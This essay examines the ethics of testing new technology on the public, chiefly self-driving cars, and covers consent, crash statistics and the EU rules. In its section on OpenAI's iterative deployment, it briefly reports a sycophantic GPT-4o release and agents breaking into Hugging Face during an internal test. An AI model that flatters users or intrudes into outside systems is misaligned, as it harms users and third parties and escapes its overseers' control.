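A critic may object that nobody fully knows the effects of any new product, so every release is an experiment and "experimental" means no more than "new". Writers have sometimes invited this objection. Cleveland State University's *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* grants that even a new bridge may be experimental to some degree, then argues that technology should face strict ethical controls, as medical experiments do. Fisher and Lightner (2009), in *Entering the Social Experiment*, extend the idea to graduate engineering students, who they think should hear about a project's wider social dimensions before joining it.

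The objection works against the broadest version of the idea. If some releases are more experimental than others, the controls should vary accordingly, and a new kettle doesn't need an ethics review. The objection is much weaker against the narrower definitions. Krohn and Weyer themselves warn against calling every social change an experiment, and van de Poel excludes technologies that people already understand from use. Differences of degree can also be large. A driver who rents an unfamiliar model of car takes a small, well-understood risk, whereas nobody could have said how often Uber's prototype would fail to recognize a person pushing a bicycle.

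Calling a release an experiment also changes what a company has to justify. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes a research project that criticizes the assumption, shared by supporters and opponents of new technologies, that society decides once whether to introduce them. If a release is an experiment, approval on the first day is not enough. The company also needs to say what it does not yet know, how it will find out, and what result would make it stop. It has to answer these questions again when an update changes the risk.

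A public test may turn out not to be worth running. *Co-existence or displacement* (Marres, 2020) examines street trials of automated vehicles in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry. Officials and engineers said that the vehicles had to learn to deal with other road users, and the head of the government body behind the trials said it was crucial to let people experience the technology. Marres found that the trials were designed to study only interactions between vehicles and other road users, not whether they could share the street over time. She concluded that the trials did not test society, although a different design could have done so. Such a trial may still produce useful engineering data, but its organizers can't justify exposing the public by pointing to a question they aren't studying.

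Companies can also misuse the label by calling a product an experiment in the hope that people will forgive its failures as part of learning. Under van de Poel's conditions, a company that admits it doesn't know the risks takes on more duties to the people who bear them. Uber knew that its system was still in development and would sometimes fail, which was a reason to keep Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on.

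## Whether the expected benefits justify testing in public

A company that exposes people to an unproven system has to explain why the exposure is worth it, and the usual defence is a count of lives. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Set out in full, the argument is:

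1. Human drivers kill many people and will go on doing so.
2. Automated cars are safer than human drivers, or soon will be.
3. They cannot become safe enough without driving among the public.
4. Their makers can repair the faults that turn up.
5. Delay therefore costs more lives than it saves.

The claim about repair is only partly supported, since Waymo may have needed six months to stop its cars passing school buses. The claim about human drivers is much better supported. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, report 39,345 deaths on US roads in 2024, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. But the rate in 1976 was 3.35, so it fell by nearly two thirds under human drivers. The benefit of automated cars therefore has to be measured against how safe the roads would become without them, rather than how safe they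 are now.

Scanlon and his co-authors, who work for Waymo, also describe airbags as a precedent. Early airbags endangered some occupants, and an estimated 320 people had been killed by airbags by 2009. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017. A regulator who had insisted on a harmless airbag would have made a terrible mistake. However, we know this because airbags succeeded, and a company releasing a new system doesn't yet know whether its system will.

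### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2017, two researchers at RAND tried to put a number on delay. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that compares yearly deaths with and without automated cars. In simplified form, the deaths in a year are

M × [(1 − a) × h + a × v],

where M is the number of miles people travel, a is the automated share of them, and h and v are the death rates per mile of human-driven and automated cars. The user decides how each of these changes over time. The model does not predict any of them.

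Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 possible futures. In each, they compared a policy of releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with a policy of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
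| Safety at that point | 10 per cent better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80 per cent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives than waiting in most of the futures in the short term. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

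These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, so the results don't support releasing cars that are less safe or whose safety is unknown. The second is that wide use makes the cars improve faster. According to the abstract of *The Enemy of Good*, the report that presents the results, waiting could match early release only if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

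Advocates of early release often leave out the report's own conclusion. It says that releasing cars just better than the average driver "may be too permissive", and that a middle ground might save the most lives, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Kalra's reason was political. One bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, which might cost more lives than any delay. (RAND discloses that her husband ran a company developing automated vehicles, and says that this did not influence the work.)

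### A worked example

Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year and automated cars drive 5 per cent of the miles. If those miles are as dangerous as average, human drivers would cause 2,000 deaths on them. Automated cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 200 lives a year.

If the cars are 20 per cent worse than human drivers for their first two years, they cause 400 extra deaths a year, or 800 in all. If they then save 200 lives a year, the lives saved will equal the extra deaths after another four years, at the end of the sixth year.

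Breaking even is not enough to justify the release, because the company might have improved the cars another way. If private testing would have produced the same 10 per cent improvement in less than six years, waiting would have saved more lives. If it would have taken ten years, early release would have saved 800 more lives than waiting. The case for release therefore depends on how much faster the cars improve on public roads than in private testing.

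The example is also sensitive to where the cars end up and to whether repair works:

- If the cars become 90 per cent safer after the two bad years, they save 1,800 lives a year and make up the loss in under six months. This is why advocates care so much about the long run.
- If the company has only an even chance of making them 10 per cent safer, and withdraws them when it fails, the expected saving is 100 lives a year and the recovery takes eight years.
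- If it leaves them on the road even when it fails, there is no recovery, because an even chance of saving 200 lives or losing 400 is an expected loss of 100 a year.

The size of the fleet matters even more. Five per cent of American driving is about 165 billion miles a year, some 600 times as far as Waymo's cars had ever driven without a driver by June 2026. A company that tested equally dangerous cars over 100 million miles a year would cause, on average, about one extra death every four years. A small fleet takes longer to encounter rare failures, but nearly all of the 800 deaths result from putting a bad system into wide use rather than from learning how to improve it.

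### Waymo's crash record

By 2026, the claim that automated cars are safer than human drivers rested on real rather than hypothetical numbers, at least for one company. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles, and people drove 222 billion in the same places.

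Crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers were not directly comparable, because companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers therefore went through 736 crashes from several companies and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash counted if an airbag went off, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left. They kept 22 per cent, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

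The sorting involved judgement, but errors in it are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers would have had to overlook about 136 reportable crashes, twice as many as they found, for Waymo's crash rate to match the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The paper was still a preprint in July 2026, and Waymo supplied the mileage data.

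Waymo publishes more recent figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 with any injury, where human drivers would have had 1,024. Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers do not audit a company's records, but the law requires Waymo to report these crashes, and anyone can download the data.

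Philip Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* questions how fair such comparisons are, since they may compare a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with drunk drivers in 20-year-old cars. Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from the counties where its cars operate and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most, though it can't adjust for the time of day. It also cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars built from 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. Nobody has compared Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

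The record is silent on several matters:

- Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national rate, 271 million miles of driving would cause about three, and Waymo does not report deaths separately.
- Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into construction zones.
- Passing a stopped school bus does not count as a crash.
- The miles come from many versions of the software, and the next update could be worse than all of them.

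Waymo's evidence on deaths comes from a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the collision, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids the fatal mistakes people make, but the simulation can't show how often it would make fatal mistakes of its own.

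More travel could also offset part of the safety gain. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent to cancel it. This understates the growth needed when the trips replace ordinary driving, because at an 80 per cent lower crash rate people would have to travel five times as far to cancel the gain. But that margin doesn't exist for trips that replace public transport, which Koopman notes is safer per passenger-mile than driving.

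### Why one company's record does not transfer

Waymo's record is evidence about Waymo's cars on the roads where they drove. Another company may use different sensors and software, choose harder roads, or do less testing before it releases an update. The abstract of *Rise of the machines* says the results apply only to the vehicles studied.

IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company published its mileage, so these counts don't show how safe their cars were. Cruise claimed a large safety advantage over human drivers, according to an interview in Autonomous Vehicle International, but had to shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

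The safety of driver assistance depends on the person supervising it. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how such a system can look safer than it is. A maker might fit a car with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and automatic steering, which causes some. The car may still crash less often than the average older car, so the maker credits the automatic steering with a benefit that comes from the emergency braking. The fair comparison is with the same car when a person is driving it. The paper cites an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

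### How much public exposure is needed

The 4brad blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* says that automated driving improves faster the more risk its developers take. But a developer can take risks without learning anything from them. When Uber cut its test crews from two operators to one, it put people in greater danger without improving its software.

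Much of the learning can happen in simulators and on closed tracks. On public roads, a trained driver can take over when the software fails, though this also carries risk. Of the 89 reportable Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 25 happened under human supervision. Developers need driverless operation only to find situations nobody had thought of, see how other road users treat a car with no driver, and measure how often serious harm occurs.

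Waymo's history suggests that this remainder is fairly small. IIHS measured the 68 per cent lower crash rate when Waymo's driverless cars accounted for about one mile in every 4,400 driven in those cities. Kalra and Groves had considered such a large improvement implausible without wide deployment. The evidence comes from one company and covers crashes, not deaths. Still, it supports the view that developers need some exposure on public roads, but not a great deal.

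In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American organization of people who have been injured or lost relatives in crashes, published a plan to tie how much the public is exposed to automated cars to the evidence of their safety. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) reviews the plan, to which the reviewer had contributed. Automated cars would have to be ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial release, and no worse than human drivers in any setting where they operate. Cars that are two or four times safer could run in supervised pilots. This answers RAND's objection to waiting, because companies could keep learning and the cars could save some lives in the meantime.

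The reviewer thinks Waymo already meets the tenfold standard, but Waymo's figures support this only for serious injuries, where its rate is about 19 times lower than human drivers'. The plan also applies the standard to injuries and crashes in general, and Waymo has between five and six times fewer injury crashes and, on IIHS's figures, about three times fewer crashes. A strict reading of the standard would have kept Waymo in supervised pilots, even though by Waymo's own count its cars have prevented more than 800 injury crashes. A tenfold standard therefore has the drawback Kalra and Groves warned about, although a lower one might let in a company with a much weaker record.

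### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI argues for releasing language models in stages mainly because it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and because society gets time to adapt. This argument does not depend on a count of lives saved or lost.

The argument for testing in public is strong for chatbots. Nobody can list in advance what hundreds of millions of people will ask a chatbot, whereas a road has rules and a limited set of users. Keeping models secret until they are much more capable would also give everyone else less time to prepare.

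Learning from release works only if harm shows up quickly, the company can stop it, and the harm done before then is small or reversible. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users could see the fault in its replies, but the rollback could not undo any impulsive acts the model had already encouraged.

The conditions become harder to meet as models become more capable. A model that helped someone plan a serious attack might show no fault until the attack took place. Releasing in stages gives limited protection when a model has hundreds of millions of users. If OpenAI gave a new version to 1 per cent of 500 million weekly users, a harm affecting one user in 100,000 would reach 50 people. If the harm were an annoying reply, OpenAI would have learned about it with little harm done, but 50 suicides or drained bank accounts would be a disaster even if the release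 went no further.

The policy also assumes that the public is exposed to a model only after the company releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so outsiders bore the risk without any of the benefits that OpenAI associates with release.

OpenAI had attributed its earlier caution over GPT-2 to a mistaken picture of how AI would arrive. But in September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and announced a pause in work on its most capable models, and by November it required safety reviews before internal use and public release. OpenAI still uses iterative deployment, but it now asks for more evidence before the first stage and relies less on the public to find faults.

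### Whether future lives excuse present negligence

Koopman and Widen object to the benefit argument even if its numbers are right. In their example, an automated car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing. A human driver who did this would probably be found negligent, and no court would acquit the driver for having saved other people. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They think the law should hold a computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible for its failures. They also point out that early release transfers risk from future road users to present ones, who may be injured so that others will be safer.

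A defender of early release can reply that a court decides who is responsible for one death, while a regulator decides what to allow on the roads, and people will die whichever way it decides. If the regulator bans a car that would halve the number of deaths, the deaths that result from the ban are just as real, even though nobody can say which people the car would have saved.

A company can pay damages for a negligent crash, and even face prosecution, while its fleet stays on the road because the cars prevent other crashes. This gives the company a reason to fix the fault without depriving everyone else of the benefit.

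People disagree more sharply over Koopman's claim that a good overall record cannot make up for negligent driving. He imagines a country where automated cars cut road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this, and he is surely right, but public opinion does not settle whether going back to 40,000 deaths would be better. The example is persuasive largely because the fault looks easy to fix. If engineers could make the cars slow down near schools, nobody would have to choose between the two death tolls.

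Koopman's objection is therefore strongest when the company knows about a fault and could easily prevent the harm. The lives that automated cars may one day save do not excuse Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking. Koopman thinks companies should be free to deploy imperfect cars if the cars meet all of his minimum standards, which include a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers and no driving for which a person would lose their licence.

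The choice is harder when a precaution would give up a large benefit, as when the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and human drivers have 3.25, so every million miles that passengers travelled with human drivers instead would lead to nearly three more injury crashes. Nobody has measured the opposing risk that a Waymo car would hit a child getting off a bus. But Waymo could have kept most of the benefit and removed most of the risk by keeping its cars off streets with school bus stops at those hours, or by programming them to stay stopped whenever it was unclear whether they could pass a bus.

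## Consent, fairness and who may accept the risk

Even if automated cars prevent more injuries than they cause, a child getting off a school bus in Austin has never agreed to share the street with one. Menon (2017) points out that judging risks by total harm alone leaves out whether people consented to them and who is responsible for them.

Critics who start from consent argue that it is wrong to put people at risk for the benefit of others without their agreement, unless there is some special justification. They say public tests do this, because the people put at risk haven't agreed to it and the company runs the tests mainly to benefit itself and future customers. They conclude that public testing is wrong unless the company can supply such a justification.

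Whether a test adds risk depends on what would have been on the road instead. If a robotaxi replaces a human-driven taxi and has fewer injury crashes, it makes pedestrians safer. By Waymo's own figures, this is true of many of its paid trips. But Uber's test car in Tempe carried only its operator. Without the test, there would have been one fewer car on the road that night, so the fair comparison is with no car.

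Tesla's customers have accepted some risk by switching the software on, but pedestrians and the people in the next lane haven't agreed to the tests. Pedestrians may share the benefit later if traffic becomes safer. The company, however, gets its data straight away, and someone injured in a test may never benefit.

The moral premise is the hardest to assess. Without exceptions it would forbid ordinary driving, which also endangers strangers who haven't agreed to it.

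### When one person may put another at risk

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for sending the repairman and ten for releasing the gas. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights, but he does not claim that the manager must release the gas. If so, expected deaths alone don't determine what the manager may do.

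An absolute right not to be put at risk would make society impossible. An exception for very small risks would need a cutoff, and Hansson finds no basis for one in traditional theories of rights. Requiring actual consent doesn't work either, because people could veto each other's driving or coal fires until nobody could do anything.

Hansson therefore proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. He tries a series of rules for when they do:

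| Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless... | Hansson's verdict |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to somebody outweighs it | Lets one person suffer for another's gain |
| a greater benefit to her outweighs it | Would stop nearly all traffic, because she gains nothing from strangers' driving |
| that is so, or several people face the same risk under a system that benefits her | Allows driving, but not exchanges of different risks |
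| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Allows a protected class to leave the dangerous jobs to people who barely gain |
| it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | His preliminary answer |

Under the last rule, a pedestrian need not benefit from the particular test car that passes her, as long as the whole system makes her better off and gives her a fair share of the advantages. The rule also requires a company to justify exposing her to the risk, not just to show that the risk is worth taking for society.

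The rule is vague about what "works to her advantage" should be measured against. Almost any test would pass if compared with a world without modern transport. It seems fairer to compare the same streets with and without the test, since a company can cancel a test without abolishing cars. Even then, nobody can calculate the advantage of a prototype whose risk is unknown. For such a test, the rule is more useful as a reason to limit exposure and stop if the results are bad.

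The argument from consent also applies to human drivers. The philosophers Sparrow and Howard argue that once driverless cars pose a lower risk to third parties than human drivers, there will be a compelling moral case against letting people drive. Someone who objects to test cars because they endanger strangers should therefore also object to human driving if a safer alternative exists.

### Protections borrowed from medicine

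In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) want companies to adopt some of the protections that patients have in medical trials. They call a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, even when it works as intended, so their examples include social media as well as cars.

Millar and Heppner want subjects to know that they are in an experiment, what it is for and what risks are foreseeable, and to have a meaningful chance to opt out. One of their examples is an experiment, published in 2014, in which Facebook altered the emotional tone of the posts users saw. The data set covered 689,003 people. The researchers said users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but Millar and Heppner reply that the usual licence agreements don't amount to informed consent.

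This demand is practical for software with registered users. OpenAI could have asked people before testing the flattering version of GPT-4o on them, and kept the old version for those who declined. It is much less practical on a street, and Millar and Heppner do not explain how a pedestrian would opt out.

Their demand for a "standard of care" protects pedestrians better, because it doesn't depend on their consent. Researchers who test a new treatment must normally give every patient the best proven care available. In Tempe, the equivalent was Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off. A developer may argue, as Uber did, that an old safeguard can interfere with the new system. Medical guidelines allow researchers to withhold an established treatment if the evidence suggests that the new one will be at least as good. Uber had not shown this about its software,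 and after the crash it managed to test with Volvo's braking switched on.

Millar and Heppner also want companies to report harmful events, as drug makers must. Future subjects could learn about the risks from these reports, and an industry standard could require a company to halt a test when harm passed an agreed threshold. Millar and Heppner don't specify the threshold, but it can't simply be a number of crashes. They cite a report of 736 crashes and 17 deaths involving Tesla's automated driving systems since 2019, but nobody can tell how dangerous the systems were without knowing the distance driven.

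A regulator might cap a pilot at 4 million miles, over which human drivers would injure about three people, and stop it early if there is an eighth injury. If injuries occur independently, a car as safe as human drivers has only about a 1 per cent chance of being stopped. A car ten times as dangerous would typically reach the limit after about a million miles, but one twice as dangerous would complete the pilot about three times in four. To catch moderately dangerous cars more often, the regulator has to set a lower limit and accept more false alarms.

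Millar and Heppner do not ask for randomized trials, onerous testing before every release, or rules that treat all AI like drugs. They leave open whether the protections should be voluntary or required by law. The objection that drug-style regulation would stop development therefore does not apply to their proposal.

### Asking everyone on the street

A company testing a car on public roads can't ask every pedestrian for consent, and this is the most common objection to requiring it. A sign on the car tells people about the test but gives them no choice, and someone who lives on the route can't avoid the test.

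Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, accept that passengers can consent before they get into a test car but other road users can't. They look for an alternative in emergency medicine, where paramedics can't ask an unconscious patient to join a study. US rules let an ethics board approve such research if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish enough about the study afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by public authorities can play much of this role for car tests if the authorities have good information.

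The comparison supports the procedure better than it supports the test. The US rules for emergency research also require that the patients' lives be in danger, that existing treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory, and that the study offer some prospect of benefiting the patients themselves. A healthy person crossing the road needs no treatment, so a test on them doesn't meet these conditions. When people are difficult to ask, someone independent has to look after their interests, and the difficulty doesn't give a company a reason to endanger them. The reply also doesn't help a company that could have asked people and didn't, as with the users of a chatbot.

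### The learner driver

Another reply is that road users already put up with learner drivers. The consultancy Reed Mobility (2023) notes that training a driving system by repeated exposure to road scenarios resembles the way people learn to drive. Nobody asks pedestrians for their consent before a 17-year-old's first lesson, so it can't always be wrong to expose people to an inexperienced driver without it.

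A learner, however, has an experienced driver in the next seat, who would probably be hurt in the same crash. Professional instructors often have their own brake pedal. Learners also make frequent mistakes, which keeps the supervisor alert. A driving system may perform well for hours, so its supervisor's attention tends to lapse, as the Uber operator's did. Tesla's customers may also find that an update has changed how the system behaves. Sparrow and Howard think systems that rely on human supervision are likely to be dangerous when ordinary people use them.

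A car with no one at the wheel is comparable to a driver who has already passed the test, not to a learner, so it matters who tested it. A driving examiner has nothing to gain from whether a learner passes. In Arizona in 2018, Uber itself decided that its cars were ready for public roads, although it stood to gain from that decision.

Driving lessons and public tests of self-driving cars also differ in who can stop them. A supervisor can end a lesson immediately, and a court or licensing authority can take away a bad driver's licence. Uber's operator could stop the car, but her employer decided whether the programme continued, and the state stepped in only after the fatal crash. A fault in a fleet's software may also affect thousands of cars at once, while a learner's bad habit affects only one.

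In Hansson's terms, learning to drive is part of a fairly even exchange. Most adults have been learners or depend on people who were, and each generation tolerates the next one's learners. A pedestrian exposed to Uber's prototype imposes no comparable risk on the company's managers. She may gain a useful taxi service, but only if the test succeeds and she can afford the fares.

The comparison with learner drivers therefore supports public testing under limited conditions, with an attentive supervisor and an outside authority that decides when the supervisor may leave the car. It does not support letting one company develop the system, supervise its tests and decide when supervision can end.

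### Consent by elected bodies

Governments accept risks on everyone's behalf when they set speed limits or allow a factory to open. A defender of public testing can say that elected bodies may do the same for automated cars. This is the best of the replies, because asking millions of people individually for consent is impossible, and voters can still punish the officials who make the decision for them.

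An official who never examined a test can hardly have consented to it for the public. A body that consents for the public needs to know the risks, be free to refuse, and be able to reverse its decision when the results come in. A company could help by setting out who is accepting the risk and why. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* proposes an "ethics assurance case", meant to show that a company's design and safety decisions follow from a stated ethical position.

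A vote also doesn't guarantee fairness. If most voters ride in robotaxis and a minority walk, the majority could approve a test that mainly endangers the minority. Under Hansson's rule, the test would still need to be fair to the people who walk.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The staged permits address one complaint about the learner comparison, because an outside authority decides when a car may run without a human driver.

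California's DMV and Public Utilities Commission are both state agencies. A company has to notify a city before it tests driverless cars there, but doesn't need the city's agreement. In August 2023, San Francisco officials objected that robotaxis were getting in the way of fire crews, but the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city could not block the expansion. In October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which the city had no power to do, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

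Cities have gained some influence since then. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to clear its cars from an area, and police can report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV. These powers apply to incidents, though, and a city still can't end a test. Texas law also leaves the regulation of automated cars to the state, so the Austin school district could ask Waymo to stay off the roads at certain hours but could not order it to.

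There are good reasons not to give every city a veto. A taxi may cross several cities in an hour, and a city might refuse cars that would make its streets safer. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that low tolerance for accidents caused by driverless vehicles may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. But a city or school district often sees local harm first. A state could let it briefly halt the cars on particular streets or at particular hours, and the halt would lapse unless the state confirmed it. Under that rule, Waymo's cars could have kept running in most of Austin while regulators looked at the school-bus videos.

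State officials also need better information than companies have given them. California requires annual reports of "disengagements", in which the software fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. Goedicke and colleagues found that many of Waymo's entries read "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances", which doesn't give a regulator much information.

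### The European rules on testing

The EU's AI Act requires individual consent for some tests. Article 60 lets companies test high-risk AI systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The article originally covered only systems that count as high-risk because of their use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, in fields such as employment and education.

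The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Article 60 now also covers products under the safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products under Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft, the new *Article 60a* lets member states choose whether to allow public tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission, and the company must agree a testing plan with the responsible authority.

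The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires companies to obtain freely given, informed consent before a test begins. Companies must explain the test's aims, its conditions and how long a person will take part. People may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Companies must date and document the consent and give the person a copy. The Act's *Recital 141* mentions an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the test impossible.

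These requirements suit a test of hiring software, where the company knows who the applicants are, but they fit cars badly. The Act defines a "subject" as someone who participates in the test. A passenger clearly participates, but it is doubtful whether a pedestrian does. If pedestrians count as subjects, no company could lawfully test a car on an ordinary street, because it would need a signed form from everyone there. A court would probably decide that they don't count, in which case the consent rule would protect passengers, who are easy to ask, but not pedestrians.

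Article 60a keeps Article 60's condition of informed consent but leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. A collision, unlike an employer's rejection of an application, can't be reversed. For bystanders, the more useful safeguards are probably the rules on serious incidents, which do apply to cars. A company must report such an incident and, if it can't reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test. This is close to what Millar and Heppner ask for.

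Article 61 and the amended testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. The duties for finished high-risk systems apply later. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Section A.

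The consent rules also don't apply once a product is on the market, because the Act treats real-world testing as something that happens before then. A company that releases a system and then learns from its users, as under iterative deployment, doesn't need their consent under Article 61, even if it updates the system for years and has millions of customers. Article 61 wouldn't cover most general-purpose chatbots anyway, because they aren't high-risk systems under the Act.

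### Who bears the risk and who profits

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests starting from the roles people play. Someone may be exposed to a risk, benefit from it, or decide about it, and some combinations of these roles are ethically suspect. For automated driving, the roles fall roughly like this:

| | Exposed to the risk? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
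| Robotaxi passenger | Yes | Yes | Whether to ride |
| Tesla customer using Full Self-Driving | Yes | Yes | Whether to switch it on |
| Pedestrian on a test route | Yes | Perhaps later | No |
| The company's managers and investors | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| State regulator | Hardly | Indirectly | If the law requires a permit |

The pedestrian's position is worrying because she bears a risk that the company's managers chose for her, and they profit from it while she does not.

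Companies also choose where to test. In December 2016 Uber refused to apply for a testing permit in California. The state revoked the registrations of its test cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no permit and whose governor welcomed them. People in Tempe were exposed to the risk partly because their state had looser rules. Goedicke and colleagues warn that companies may go "jurisdiction shopping" in this way, which is an argument for common minimum rules.

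It is harder to say whether poorer neighbourhoods bear more of the risk. That depends on where the cars drive, at what hours, and how many people walk there. The state reports that Goedicke and colleagues examined did not include the locations of the disengagements. People near the test routes may be the first to get a taxi service, which would be some return for the risk. People in Tempe could ride in Uber's test cars from February 2017, with an operator on board, but the service ended when Uber closed its Arizona programme after the crash.

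Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies compensate the public with data. Companies would share a modest amount about routine driving, more about each disengagement, and as much as possible about each collision. Routine data would arrive almost immediately and incident data within a week or two. An independent body would manage it, much as the non-profit company MITRE does with American aviation safety data. Cities could learn where people walk and which roads need repair. Rival companies could check their software against a dangerous situation without encountering it on the road.

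Existing rules vary widely. Singapore makes companies fit a data recorder that stores information in a government-approved format. Sweden lets companies decide what is relevant to report about an incident and gives them up to a year to report it.

Companies can object that sharing data would give competitors knowledge that was expensive to acquire. Goedicke and colleagues reply that the data would not reveal a company's algorithms, and that US courts would be unlikely to treat the requirement as a seizure of property. Their reply is weaker for collisions, because data detailed enough to reconstruct a crash might also show rivals how the software works. The case for sharing collision data is still strong, because if two companies have to learn the same lesson separately, the public is exposed to the same risk twice.

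The cars also raise a privacy problem, because they film people who never agreed to that either. For many purposes, a company could share the number of pedestrians on a street without sharing the footage. Incident reports can omit where a passenger's trip began and ended.

Shared data benefits the public as a whole, but it doesn't help the person whose leg the car broke. She is owed money, and it would be unfair to make her prove which part of a secret program was at fault. A state could require testing companies to pay into a fund that compensates anyone their cars injure, whoever was to blame. If the average claim were $100,000, a company whose fleet injured people as often as human drivers do would pay about 7.5 cents a mile. If its fleet injured people ten times as often, it would pay 75 cents a mile, which would give it a financial reason to end a dangerous test early.
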